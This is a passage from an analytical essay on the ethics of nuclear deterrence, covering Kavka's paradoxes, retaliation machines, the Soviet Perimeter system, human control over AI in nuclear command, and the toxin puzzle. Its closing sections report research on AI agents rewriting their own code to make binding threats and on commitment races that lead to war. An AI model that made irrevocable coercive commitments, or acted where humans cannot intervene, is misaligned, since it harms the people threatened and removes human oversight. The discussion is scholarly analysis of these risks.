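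Britain's deterrent depends on the enemy's fear that the letter might say "retaliate". As long as the letter stays secret, a prime minister who writes "do not retaliate" deters the enemy just as well as one who orders the destruction of Moscow. Kavka's defence of the deterrent intention therefore gives a prime minister almost no help in deciding what to write. It relies on the good an intention does merely because someone has it, and an intention that the enemy cannot detect does no such good. A prime minister who orders retaliation therefore has to believe that retaliation itself could be right.

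Lewis's argument is not much help to the prime minister either. Under it, a commander may strike if the evidence he has after an attack makes a strike seem likely to save lives, but the prime minister writes his letter with no such evidence. An unconditional order to retaliate would also undermine Lewis's reason for thinking that crews should obey, since the person who gave it would have known less about the attack than the officer reading it. The instruction to use one's own judgement is closer to what Lewis recommended, but it leaves the decision to a submarine commander who may have little news from home and can hardly ask for more without revealing his position.

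## Handing retaliation to machines

A British submarine commander who opens a letter ordering retaliation can still refuse to fire. A government that feared this could build a device to retaliate in his place. After an attack, nobody would have to choose to kill millions of people, so nobody would need to plan that choice beforehand. But someone would still have to build the device and set its targets.

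### Three kinds of retaliator

A defender whose resolve the enemy doubts can hand retaliation to vengeful people, to a machine or, as Kavka suggested, to his own altered future self. A machine has some moral advantages over the other two. A vengeful general might start a war himself, and a good man who makes himself vengeful loses his virtue, whereas a machine has none to lose. The machine's owner also doesn't have to intend an act that he knows he will have conclusive reasons not to do. He only has to think it best to switch the machine on today, as a rational and good person might well do. A machine therefore seems to avoid Kavka's paradoxes about good people who can't form the intention to retaliate and may have to corrupt themselves. It may not avoid his first paradox, since switching the machine on might be as wrong as intending to retaliate.

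In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn took the idea to its extreme by imagining a doomsday machine that would destroy the earth if nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. He wanted to show what was wrong with judging a deterrent only by how frightening and certain it is, not to recommend the machine. He objected that it would kill too many people and that nobody could control it. Dworkin imagined a milder retaliation machine, which would launch American missiles at the attacker's homeland. It would kill roughly the same people as ordinary retaliation, but nobody could change their mind and stop it.

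### Credibility and error

Dworkin pointed out that the machine lowers the risk of retaliation by making the threat more credible and an attack therefore less likely. But it also raises that risk, because retaliation is certain if an attack comes anyway.

In the example used earlier to explain Kavka's argument, an attack and the retaliation would each kill 100 million people, and a government that intends to retaliate faces a 1 per cent chance of attack. Suppose that its leaders would in fact hold back half the time. Expected deaths are then 0.01 × 150 million, or 1.5 million. Now suppose that a machine would halve the chance of an attack, but that there is also a chance f that it fires by mistake and the enemy replies in kind. Expected deaths are:

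0.005 × 200 million + f × 200 million = (1 + 200f) million

The machine is better only if f is below 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400. Even then, it raises the chance that the government will destroy the enemy's cities from 0.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent plus f. McMahan's principle that it is wrong to risk doing wrong therefore counts slightly more against the machine than against the leaders, although the machine saves lives overall.

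Warning systems have made serious mistakes. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the alert. A machine set to retaliate when the satellites detected a launch might have started a war. Setting it to wait for explosions would have prevented it from reacting to this false alarm, but a warhead accident or a terrorist's bomb might still trigger it.

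A government might try to get the benefits of both arrangements by announcing an automatic machine and secretly keeping a switch to turn it off. It would then be bluffing about the machine, and the enemy might find out. After an attack, its leaders would also have to decide whether to use the switch, the decision the machine was supposed to spare them.

### Lackey's argument and Dworkin's reply

The philosopher Douglas Lackey used such a device to argue against Kavka. Dworkin quotes the argument, which has three steps:

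1. If it would be wrong to retaliate after an attack, it is wrong to build a device that would force one to retaliate, provided there is a real chance of an attack.
2. An intention to retaliate is relevantly like such a device, because it prepares one to do the same thing in the same circumstances.
3. It is therefore wrong to form the intention.

Dworkin leaves the second step implicit. He replies that the argument begs the question, because Kavka has no reason to accept the first step. Kavka already thinks a defender may accept a small risk of retaliating wrongly to prevent an attack. A machine merely fixes that risk at a level he has judged acceptable. To be consistent, Kavka should allow the machine too, other things being equal.

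Dworkin is right about the logic, but many people find Lackey's first step plausible, and courts sometimes reason the same way. In 1967, an Iowa couple, Edward and Bertha Briney, set up a shotgun in an empty farmhouse to fire at anyone who opened the bedroom door. It badly injured Marvin Katko, who had broken in to look for old bottles and jars. In 1971, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of damages to Katko, citing a rule that a landowner may not do with a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person, which in this case was to shoot someone for stealing jars.

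Katko v. Briney does not refute Kavka, since the Brineys were protecting jars and he is concerned with preventing the deaths of millions. But it shows that a killing carried out by a device is still the act of the person who set it. If anything, the owner's responsibility is easier to see than that of a leader who intends to retaliate, because switching the device on is the last thing the owner does, while the leader can tell himself that he may still change his mind.

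Defenders of the wrongful intentions principle could therefore condemn the machine's owner without changing their argument. He intends missiles to destroy cities if an attack comes, even though he does not intend to press a button himself, just as someone who posts a letter bomb intends to kill the person who opens it. Dworkin rejected Lackey's argument, but he also thought the retaliation machine impermissible, because he believed nobody is entitled to threaten noncombatants, whether with a machine or in person.

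### Theories on which the threat comes first

Lackey judged the device by asking whether a person may do what it does. Other philosophers, who were mostly thinking about crime and self-defence, started by asking whether one may set up the device, and then tried to justify carrying out ordinary threats.

In *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander (1980) distinguishes preventing crime from giving criminals what they deserve. He argues that punishing a criminal to prevent crime is more like locking a door or putting valuables in a safe than like retribution, and that such punishment need not fit the crime. As Finkelstein explains Alexander's theory, the threatened harm must discourage a wrongful act, and people must know about it in advance. If these conditions hold, one may set a machine to inflict the harm, and if one may use a machine, one may also inflict the harm by hand.

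Alexander accepts some startling results. According to Finkelstein, his theory would allow a town to guard its courthouse lawn with an automatic machine gun, provided it gave trespassers enough warning. *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment* (Cogley 2017) discusses Alexander's argument that if he may move his rose bushes to an island surrounded by sharks to stop people from stealing them, he may also dig a moat and fill it with sharks. Cogley replies that using a natural danger differs from creating a new one. The example suggests a flaw in the comparison to a locked door, which keeps people out without killing them.

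Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, developed a more careful version of the argument. He held that people have a right to protect themselves by threatening would-be attackers. He imagined devices that automatically identify and punish offenders, and argued that people may use them in self-protection. He thought that using these devices was morally equivalent to having humans make the threats and carry out the punishments. He therefore concluded that the right to punish comes from the right to threaten, and that punishing an offender does not violate their rights if the threat did not.

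Cogley objects that the devices differ importantly from punishment, because the owner has no further choice to make once he has set up the device and an offence occurs. Cogley reports that Quinn admitted that the owner therefore foresees the harm but does not intend it. If so, a nuclear power might invoke the doctrine of double effect to defend its retaliation machine. But it is hard to believe that an owner who has programmed a device to destroy a particular city does not intend the harm. He may hope that the device never fires, and the threat would work just as well if a hidden fault prevented it from firing, but he has still chosen that the city will be destroyed if the enemy attacks.

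#### Farrell's desert island

Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990), shares Quinn's interest in these devices but denies that they are equivalent to threats. He begins with self-defence. If someone knowingly and wrongly puts you in a position where one of you must suffer harm, justice allows you to choose that he suffers it, as long as the harm you do is roughly proportional. The same principle can sometimes justify deterrent violence. If an attack on you would encourage others to attack you unless you hit back, your attacker has made you less safe, and you may harm him to restore your safety.

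Farrell then imagines that you share a desert island with one other person, who will try to kill you unless something stops him. Farrell thinks you may set up a device that will kill him if he attacks, provided that this is the only way to stop him and you tell him about it. The other person has no right to attack you, and he can avoid all danger by leaving you alone.

Now suppose you threaten to kill him yourself. He ignores the threat and attacks you, but the attack fails. He then has a complete change of heart, and you know for certain he will never attack anyone again. Farrell holds that, leaving retribution aside, you may not kill him. Carrying out a threat is a separate action from making it and needs its own justification when the time comes, whereas setting up the device was only one action to justify.

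Farrell's usual reason is that people soon stop believing someone who never carries out her threats. She may therefore carry out a justified threat if doing so would make her safer in the future. The attacker could object that her credibility is at stake only because she chose to threaten him. Farrell answers that if morality allowed people to make threats but never to carry them out, conscientious people would be almost defenceless against everyone else.

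This reasoning gives little support to retaliation after an all-out nuclear attack. The attacked state would have little safety left to protect, and it would not need a reputation for carrying out its threats if it no longer existed. The machine is easier to justify on Farrell's theory because its owner needs a reason only when he sets it up. But the machine on the island would also kill the man who had a change of heart. If the owner could add a switch to spare that man without making the device less effective, the owner ought to add it.

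#### Finkelstein's test

Finkelstein calls a practice preemptive if it works by threatening people with harm that one would not otherwise be allowed to inflict on them. One of her examples is the common-law rule that allowed police to shoot a fleeing suspect after warning him to stop. She thinks Alexander and Quinn use the device to avoid the difficult part of justifying such practices. Someone who sets up a device decides on the threat and the harm together, while a police officer who has warned a suspect must decide again whether to shoot if he keeps running.

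She therefore asks whether a person could still justify the harm at that moment. On her test, the benefit of the threat is the extra chance it gave of preventing the wrongful act, and this benefit must outweigh the *whole* harm of carrying out the threat. If a person could hand the decision to a machine, the benefit would only have to outweigh that harm multiplied by the probability of having to carry out the threat.

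The nuclear example shows how much this matters. The intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 20 to 1 per cent. In lives, the comparison is:

- benefit of the threat: 0.19 × 100 million = 19 million
- cost if a machine retaliates: 0.01 × 100 million = 1 million
- cost if a person has to decide after the attack: 100 million

The threat easily passes the test for a machine but fails the test for a person. It would pass both only if the retaliation killed fewer than 19 million people. Finkelstein thought her test explained why many people consider threats of nuclear retaliation irrational, since carrying them out would do such enormous harm.

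Her test depends on counting a chance of a benefit as a benefit, even if the benefit never arrives. She compares it to the gift of a lottery ticket, which one might be glad to receive even if it doesn't win. But a person whose ticket has lost has no reason to pay for it again, and the fact that deterrence might have worked gives an attacked government no reason to kill anyone. With the machine, nobody has to ask whether there is still a reason to retaliate, which is why it looks rational beforehand and also why it is so dangerous.

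### Whether these rights reach the innocent

These theories justify threats against people who are about to do wrong. A nuclear retaliation machine would mostly kill people who have done nothing wrong, so its defender needs to show that the right to threaten an attacker extends to threatening his compatriots.

Farrell rules this out, because his principle covers threats to harm those who wrong us and expressly excludes threats against innocent people whom a potential wrongdoer cares about. Alexander's requirement of advance notice also makes sense only if the person warned can avoid the harm by behaving well, which civilians in an enemy city cannot do. Finkelstein suggests that society might justify some threats by the benefits everyone affected could expect from them, as when two parties to a contract agree on a penalty for late work. But she adds that the penalty must not harm a third party.

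The philosopher David Boonin turned this difficulty into an objection to the self-defence theory of punishment. According to Cogley, he imagined a state that punishes criminals' children as well as the criminals, and for every child harmed saves five other innocent people from crime. If self-defence lets the state shift harm away from victims, Boonin asked, why may it not punish the children too? This case has much the same structure as nuclear deterrence, though the ratio in the example above is even more favourable, with 19 million expected lives saved to 1 million lost.

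Cogley answers that self-defence allows people to shift harm only onto those responsible for making it unavoidable, not to reduce the total harm by any means. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Deirdre Golash, Charles Manson's cellmate threatens your life. You may not kill Manson to distract the cellmate, even though Manson is guilty of terrible crimes, because he is not the one threatening you. The people of an enemy city are not threatening anyone either, and most of them have committed no crimes.

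According to Otsuka's *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* (1996), Quinn thought it wrong to punish even an aggressor solely to deter others, because that would use him as a means. Otsuka disagrees, but his argument concerns someone who has committed aggression, so it gives no reason to think that one may harm the aggressor's neighbours to deter others.

A state might instead build a machine aimed only at the leaders who ordered an attack and the forces that carried it out. The state could appeal to self-defence, but the machine would almost certainly kill other people too. In a note to *Deterrence and the Just Distribution of Harm*, Farrell (1995) concedes that no real device would harm only wrongdoers, and that everyone would know this. The state would therefore have to justify the risk and fear the machine caused as well as any deaths. None of these theories establishes a right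 to threaten a population. Defending a machine aimed at cities requires an argument about preventing catastrophes, such as Kavka's.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The nearest real counterpart to a retaliation machine is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in January 1985. Western writers often call it Dead Hand. It was designed to get a launch order to the missiles even if an American strike had destroyed the normal chain of command. Rockets would fly over the country and broadcast the order by radio. In a November 1984 test, one of these rockets transmitted an order to a missile near the Baikonur launch site, and the missile took off. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, so this part of the system did not make Perimeter a doomsday machine.

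Perimeter was unusual in how it could pass on the authority to fire. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives the fullest account, relying heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Soviet missile forces who had worked on the system. In a crisis, the leadership could switch Perimeter on and give permission in advance. A small team of officers in a deep bunker could then launch the rockets that broadcast the order to fire if they lost contact with the leadership and instruments detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but did not build one.

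Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely because it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. A leader who receives an uncertain warning may fire at once for fear of losing the chance. If he knows that others can still retaliate after his death, he can switch the system on and see whether any missiles arrive. This advantage did not depend on the enemy knowing about the system, but deterrence did, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The Soviet doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) has the same defect, because an American attack sets it off before Soviet leaders have announced it. The American analyst Bruce Blair described Perimeter publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

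There is good evidence that Perimeter existed and that its designers tested the command rockets, but the evidence on how automatic the system was is weaker. Former Soviet officials gave American researchers conflicting answers in interviews in the early 1990s, and Yarynich's account is detailed but depends largely on the memories of people who worked on the project. Much less is known about the system's current state. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but he had an obvious reason to want other countries to believe it. Nobody outside the Russian government can check whether officers still have to approve a launch.

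North Korea has made a more explicit threat. Its law of September 2022 states that if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The wording could describe standing orders to officers just as well as a machine.

### Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

Artificial intelligence could affect a nuclear decision without controlling a launch. Software might sort satellite data, estimate whether a warning is real, or suggest targets to a commander. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but that the military must never let it make the decisions.

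Several governments have committed to keeping people in control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment that year in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 2024, the US Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

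China joined the United States in a narrower commitment on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Unlike the American, British and French commitment, this statement does not mention the information on which the decision rests. It also provides no way to check whether either side complies. By the end of 2025, Russia had published no equally explicit commitment.

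The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later, it adopted another on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against the second resolution, and neither resolution binds states.

A promise of human control can mean very little in practice. Suppose a program puts the probability of an attack at 99 per cent, and an officer has four minutes to approve a launch. He can't see the raw data, and the program has never been wrong in an exercise. He can refuse, but he has almost no basis for doing so. Petrov could doubt the satellite warning because he had his own idea of what an American attack would look like.

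### Who holds the intention

If a system is fully automatic, the deterrent intention belongs to the people who decided that it would fire and chose its targets. An engineer who worked only on a radio might not share it, but a minister who approved the targets does. So does a successor who learns what the system will do and could turn it off, but leaves it running as a threat.

Requiring a person to confirm the launch does not necessarily transfer the intention to retaliate to him. If he has resolved to confirm whenever the system reports an attack, he has a conditional intention to retaliate, and so does the government that selected and trained him for this purpose. If he means to judge each case himself, he may not have decided what he would do. The government might then be relying on his indecision, as Dworkin's policy of mere possession does, or it might intend retaliation and mistakenly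 believe he is committed to it. The officer with four minutes will probably do what the program recommends, so much depends on whoever set the level of certainty at which it recommends a launch.

Human control is valuable because people sometimes catch a machine's mistakes and may refuse to commit a massacre. But it also requires officers who are willing to fire, which was Kenny's main complaint about the chain of command. A fully automatic machine would remove the need for such officers, but his objection would still apply to the ministers who ordered it.

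## How the toxin puzzle differs from nuclear deterrence

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes an offer in which a person can win a fortune just by forming an intention, but he will have no reason to carry it out and may not use outside help to form it. The ban on outside help rules out devices like a machine that retaliates automatically, which a government could use so that no one has to choose to retaliate after an attack. The idea came from a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge about Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence, and the puzzle has the same basic structure as nuclear deterrence. But the two cases differ in ways that affect how hard it is to form the intention and whether forming it would be right.

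### The offer

An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your bank account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin. Once you have the money, you can change your mind and keep it without drinking.

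Intending to drink the toxin is harder than it looks. If you plan at midnight to take the money and pour the toxin away, you don't intend to drink it. Kavka says that at most you intend to intend to drink it. Drinking the toxin and being ill for a day also wouldn't earn you the million dollars, because by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and nothing you do then can change that.

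The contract also forbids tricks. You may not hire a hitman to kill you if you fail to drink, or sign an agreement that would give everything you own to your least favourite political party in that case. Paying a hypnotist to implant the intention and arranging to forget the important facts are also forbidden. A promise to yourself would help only if you were the unusual kind of person who never releases themselves from such promises, and Kavka stipulates that you are not. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and keep muttering "I will drink that toxin."

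### What the puzzle shares with deterrence

In the toxin case, as in a special deterrent situation, the benefit comes from having the intention, and carrying it out would only make things worse. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes the puzzle as one in which people seem to have an excellent reason to intend to do something and no reason to do it. A rational person can see in advance that he will have no reason to drink the toxin, which seems to prevent him from forming the intention. Fear of the toxin isn't the obstacle, since he would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars.

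Kavka concluded that people have only partial control over what they intend. He thought an intention was a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than a command that people could simply give themselves at midnight. People can't believe something just because believing it would be profitable, since their beliefs depend on their evidence. In the same way, he wrote, "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action".

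Kavka's paper on deterrence dealt only with conditional intentions. *Just Imagine* (2023) explains that the toxin puzzle extended his conclusion to unconditional ones. So the difficulty of forming a deterrent intention doesn't arise because the intention is conditional.

Standard decision theory has trouble with both kinds of case because it usually assigns values to the results of what people do, not to what they intend. Drinking the toxin could leave you ill and rich or just ill, depending on what you intended the night before. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, Van Hees and Roy (2007) propose changes to the theory to allow for this. They see the puzzle as mainly a conflict between acting consistently with one's intentions and doing what has the best outcome.

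### Whether the time to act will come

Someone who accepts the billionaire's offer knows that the time to drink the toxin will come, while a government that forms a deterrent intention expects that it will probably never have to retaliate. The low probability of retaliation makes the deterrent intention easier to justify. In the earlier numerical example, the possibility of retaliation adds only 1 million expected deaths.

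The low probability of an attack does little to make the intention to retaliate easier to form. On Kavka's account, a rational defender has to ask what reasons she would have to retaliate if the attack came, and those reasons are the same whether the chance of attack is 1 per cent or 90. But it is easier to avoid thinking about an unlikely event than about drinking a toxin tomorrow afternoon. A minister may serve for years without asking himself whether he would retaliate, and may mistake a habit of repeating official policy for an intention.

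If the defender were certain that no attack would come, she might have no intention to retaliate. Kavka attributes this view to Kenny and concedes that what someone is inclined to do in circumstances she is sure will never arise may be too "idle" to count as more than a wish or a fantasy. But he denies that this matters morally, because his defence of deterrence requires only a good enough chance of success.

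### Why Gauthier would drink the toxin but not retaliate

In his 1987 book, Kavka used the toxin puzzle against Gauthier's earlier claim that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to carry it out. Kavka thought that if you somehow formed the intention to drink the toxin and received the money, it would obviously be irrational to then drink it, so Gauthier's principle was false.

Gauthier rejected the counterexample because he thought it was rational to drink. He imagined that the only way to convince the billionaire was to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. A million dollars would be worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Gauthier argued that it would be even better simply to make up your mind to drink and avoid the miserable night.

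This shows that being able to make up your mind would be useful, but not that drinking the toxin would be rational. Unlike the person who slept in bed, the person on the couch no longer has a choice in the morning. Gauthier foresaw this reply and answered that, if it were right, a rational person would have to outwit her own rationality. But Parfit's objection to the argument about retaliation applies here too, since a disposition can be useful to have but irrational to act on.

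Even if Gauthier was right about the toxin, his argument would not justify retaliation. Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid a day's illness. If you form the intention and drink the toxin, you are still $990,000 better off than if you had refused the $1 million offer. A defender who retaliates after a threat fails is no better off than if she had never made the threat, so Gauthier could hold in 1994 that it is rational to drink the toxin but normally irrational to carry out a failed threat.

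In the toxin puzzle, the time to drink the toxin still comes after you have won the million dollars, whereas successful deterrence removes the occasion to retaliate. This makes the deterrent intention easier to justify in advance. But it is harder to form for someone who accepts Gauthier's later view, because she knows that she would have to act on it only after it had failed and left her worse off.

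### Who would be harmed

The toxin would harm only the person who chose to drink it, and only for a day. Drinking it might be foolish, but it wouldn't be wrong, so the wrongful intentions principle doesn't apply. Nuclear retaliation would kill millions of people who had not agreed to the bargain and would gain nothing from it.

We therefore learn little about the moral paradoxes from the toxin puzzle. In *A New Paradox of Deterrence* (1998), Farrell explains that Kavka used those paradoxes to challenge the three bridge principles. Someone could solve the toxin puzzle without deciding whether any of these principles is true.

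To turn the toxin puzzle into a moral one, suppose that a kidnapper will release a thousand hostages tomorrow morning if, at midnight, you intend to poison a child in the afternoon. As with deterrence, the intention would save many lives and carrying it out would be murder. But Kavka's defence of deterrent intentions would be hard to apply here, because it allows only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. A deterrent intention can meet this condition because it makes an attack unlikely. The afternoon will come whatever you intend, so the risk of poisoning the child is small only if you will probably change your mind. If you expect to change your mind, you don't really have the intention. Conditionality therefore matters to the moral defence of a deterrent intention, although it made no difference to whether the intention was puzzling.

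The deterrent intention can also be easier for some people to form because retaliation harms others. Almost everyone has a reason not to make himself ill, but Kavka's vengeful person, who is indifferent to the enemy's civilians, may see no reason against retaliating.

### Scanners, spies and outside help

A bluff can't win the million dollars, because Kavka assumes the scanner is perfect. Wapner (2024) estimates current lie detection is about 70 to 80 per cent accurate for both true and false statements. At 75 per cent, someone who lied about intending to drink would have a one in four chance of being paid, worth $250,000 on average. Sincerity would raise the average payment to $750,000, a gain of $500,000, which is half the gain with a perfect scanner.

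An enemy has to guess a government's intentions from its weapons, its past behaviour and whatever its spies can learn. This makes a deterrent intention harder to justify, since a bluff or an undecided government might deter just as well. The enemy also keeps watching, so a government may have to hold its deterrent intention for decades, through changes of leader and long periods when retaliation seems unthinkable, whereas in the toxin puzzle you need to have the intention only at midnight.

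A government has far more ways to acquire the intention it needs. In Kavka's story, your son, "a strategist for the Pentagon", suggests making arrangements that would force you to drink, but the contract forbids this. A government faces no such ban, so it can stake its reputation on retaliating or appoint vengeful commanders. A rational leader could even try to make himself irrational. These methods make a deterrent intention easier to acquire than an intention to drink the toxin, but they don't show that a rational person could form either one just by deciding to. Some of them would also require the self-corruption that Kavka found troubling.

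### Anger and new information

Nothing unexpected happens between midnight and the afternoon. You know at midnight exactly what the toxin will do, and the money arrives as promised. This matters because, according to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which van Hees and Roy adopt, rational people don't usually reconsider their plans unless something unforeseen happens. Bratman did not think it was rational to drink the toxin, even though his theory seems to favour drinking it. In his essay for the Kavka memorial volume, he argued that whether to stick to a plan depends partly on whether one would later be glad to have done so, and someone who had drunk the toxin would wish she hadn't.

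The defender learns a great deal from a nuclear attack. She learns that her threat has failed, which Gauthier considered a reason not to carry it out. She may also learn that retaliation would be more useful, or more destructive, than anyone had expected. Because she can't know in advance what she will learn, an intention to retaliate whatever happens is harder to justify than an intention to respond in whatever way turns out to be right.

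A nuclear attack would also make its survivors angry, whereas nothing in the toxin puzzle provokes anger. *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (2017), an article on the psychology of revenge, observes that many policymakers have credibly, and sometimes eagerly, committed themselves to nuclear retaliation. Public commitments can be insincere, but some of these policymakers plausibly meant what they said. Foreseeable anger makes a deterrent intention easier to form because it gives people a motive to retaliate. It doesn't make retaliation right, and a survivor who was glad of her revenge while she was angry might regret it for the rest of her life.

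### One person and many

In the toxin puzzle, the same person wants the million dollars, has to form the intention, and would have to drink the toxin. In a state, one leader may decide to have a deterrent, another may be in office when the attack comes, and military officers would fire the missiles. The first leader can therefore choose people who are already willing to carry out the threat. This makes the intention easier for the state to have but harder to justify, because the leader relies on other people's willingness to kill.

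It is also less clear what having an intention means for a nation. Kavka imagined a society in which every member secretly opposes retaliation but wrongly thinks that everyone else supports it. Each person intends not to take part. But if an attack came, enough of them would probably give in to what they thought their comrades expected, or fire because they thought someone else would do it anyway. Kavka thought that this nation would intend to retaliate even though none of its members did. In the opposite case, everyone in a country is determined to help get the population into shelters during an attack, but nobody has made a workable plan. Kavka denied that this country really intends to protect its people in shelters. A brain scanner that examined only individuals would give the wrong answer in both cases.

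### Whether the act has any point

Drinking the toxin achieves nothing, but retaliation might achieve something. Kavka granted that it would punish the guilty leaders, and Lewis thought that a commander could never know that a counterattack would be useless.

Even an inadequate reason can make an intention easier to form. A smoker may intend to have a cigarette after dinner because he will enjoy it, even though he believes he has better reasons not to. He may be irrational, but nobody finds his intention mysterious. In the toxin puzzle, you don't have even a bad reason to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank. A defender who wants to punish the attackers is more like the smoker, so she may be able to form the deterrent intention without any special technique. Whether she could do so rationally depends partly on whether revenge can be a rational aim. Kroon mentions the view that it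 can't, because rationality requires more than choosing effective means to whatever one wants.

### Which lessons carry over

Kavka's point that people can't intend whatever they want to applies to both cases. But philosophers still disagree about why it is so hard to intend to drink the toxin. *The Toxin Puzzle and Its Implications for a Theory of Intention* (2024) lists several explanations, which have different implications for deterrence.

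One explanation of why you can't intend to drink the toxin is that the benefits of having an intention are never real reasons to form it. If so, preventing a war is no more a reason to intend retaliation than a million dollars is a reason to intend to drink. Another explanation is that people can't intend an act without some reason to do it. You have no reason to drink the toxin, but a defender who thinks that retaliation would do some good, however little, might still be able to intend it.

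Another explanation is that people can't intend to do something they believe they won't do. The 2024 paper proposes a variant, that they can't intend to do something they believe they won't even try to do. You can be almost certain that you would leave the toxin alone once you had been paid, but a defender may expect that she would order retaliation in her grief and anger. This explanation therefore doesn't rule out her intending to retaliate, though it does rule out her intending to drink the toxin. Gauthier reached almost the opposite conclusion, that a rational person can intend to drink the toxin but can't sincerely threaten a retaliation that would destroy her.

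## AI agents that make threats

An AI agent is a program that makes decisions on someone's behalf. It may differ from the person in the toxin puzzle because its developers can write or train a response into it in advance, and because a rival may be able to inspect its code. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have therefore taken up Schelling's questions about credible threats. One proposal for relations between states is explicitly modelled on mutual assured destruction.

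### Why a program may be easier to believe

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists the inability to make credible threats or promises as an important cause of failed cooperation. People who promise to repay a loan or threaten to sue can always change their minds. If two AI agents could read each other's source code, each could check what the other would do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this could help them verify cooperative commitments, but could also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

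Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point in his 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem*. He thought that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person across most tasks, could bind itself to something devastating just by altering its code. People can rarely make such binding commitments. When a friend of his was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to carry out the threat.

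*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. The extortion would work better if the criminals could bind themselves to restore the files after payment. Credible threats could also make coercion with AI-controlled weapons more common. But such commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents. Dworkin's retaliation machine was also credible because no human could intervene. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

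The argument works best for a short program that both sides can read and neither can secretly replace. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell just by reading them what the model will do in a crisis. A rival who saw the training records might learn that the developer had rewarded retaliation, but would still have to guess how the model would act in a situation unlike any it was trained on. The developer could also show the rival one model and use another.

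### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other has to choose between 1 and −9, so he swerves.

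Each driver therefore wants to be the first to commit. Suppose that both would otherwise swerve, and let r be the chance that the other driver has already thrown out his wheel without her noticing. Her expected payoffs are:

- if she commits: 5(1 − r) − 9r = 5 − 14r
- if she doesn't: 3(1 − r) + 1r = 3 − 2r

Committing is better as long as r is below one in six. If both drivers reason this way at the same moment, they crash.

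Kokotajlo called this kind of contest a commitment race. An agent that cares only about consequences gives way to any commitment it has already learned about, so being "first" depends on what each side knows rather than on who commits earlier in time. Such an agent therefore has a reason to commit before learning much about its rivals, even though it would choose more wisely if it waited.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each rewrite themselves to punish bullies, but they adopt different theories of fair bargaining. For instance, suppose they must share 12 units of a resource, of which the second can use only 6. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 6 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had, so the first gets 8 and the second gets 4. If the first insists on 8 and the second on 6, they demand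 14 units between them. Each regards the other as a bully, and they end up locked into a war.

Kokotajlo argued that the pressure to commit early could lead even intelligent agents to do so before they were wise enough to foresee and avoid this mistake. He was not certain that the problem was serious, and he accepted that in everyday life concern for reputation usually keeps people from making or giving in to threats. His argument is most worrying for agents that expect to meet only once, with a great deal at stake.

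In Schelling's account, someone who makes a threat gains by binding himself to it only if his opponent learns of the commitment in time to hold back. If both sides commit without knowing that the other has done so, neither threat can deter anyone, but both sides still have to carry out their threats. Under Gauthier's later theory, they should stop because they can see that their plans have failed, but agents that have made their commitments irrevocable cannot do so.

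### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless substitute target for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In that post, Baumann suggested giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal in the hope that anyone who threatened the agent would target it instead of something that mattered.

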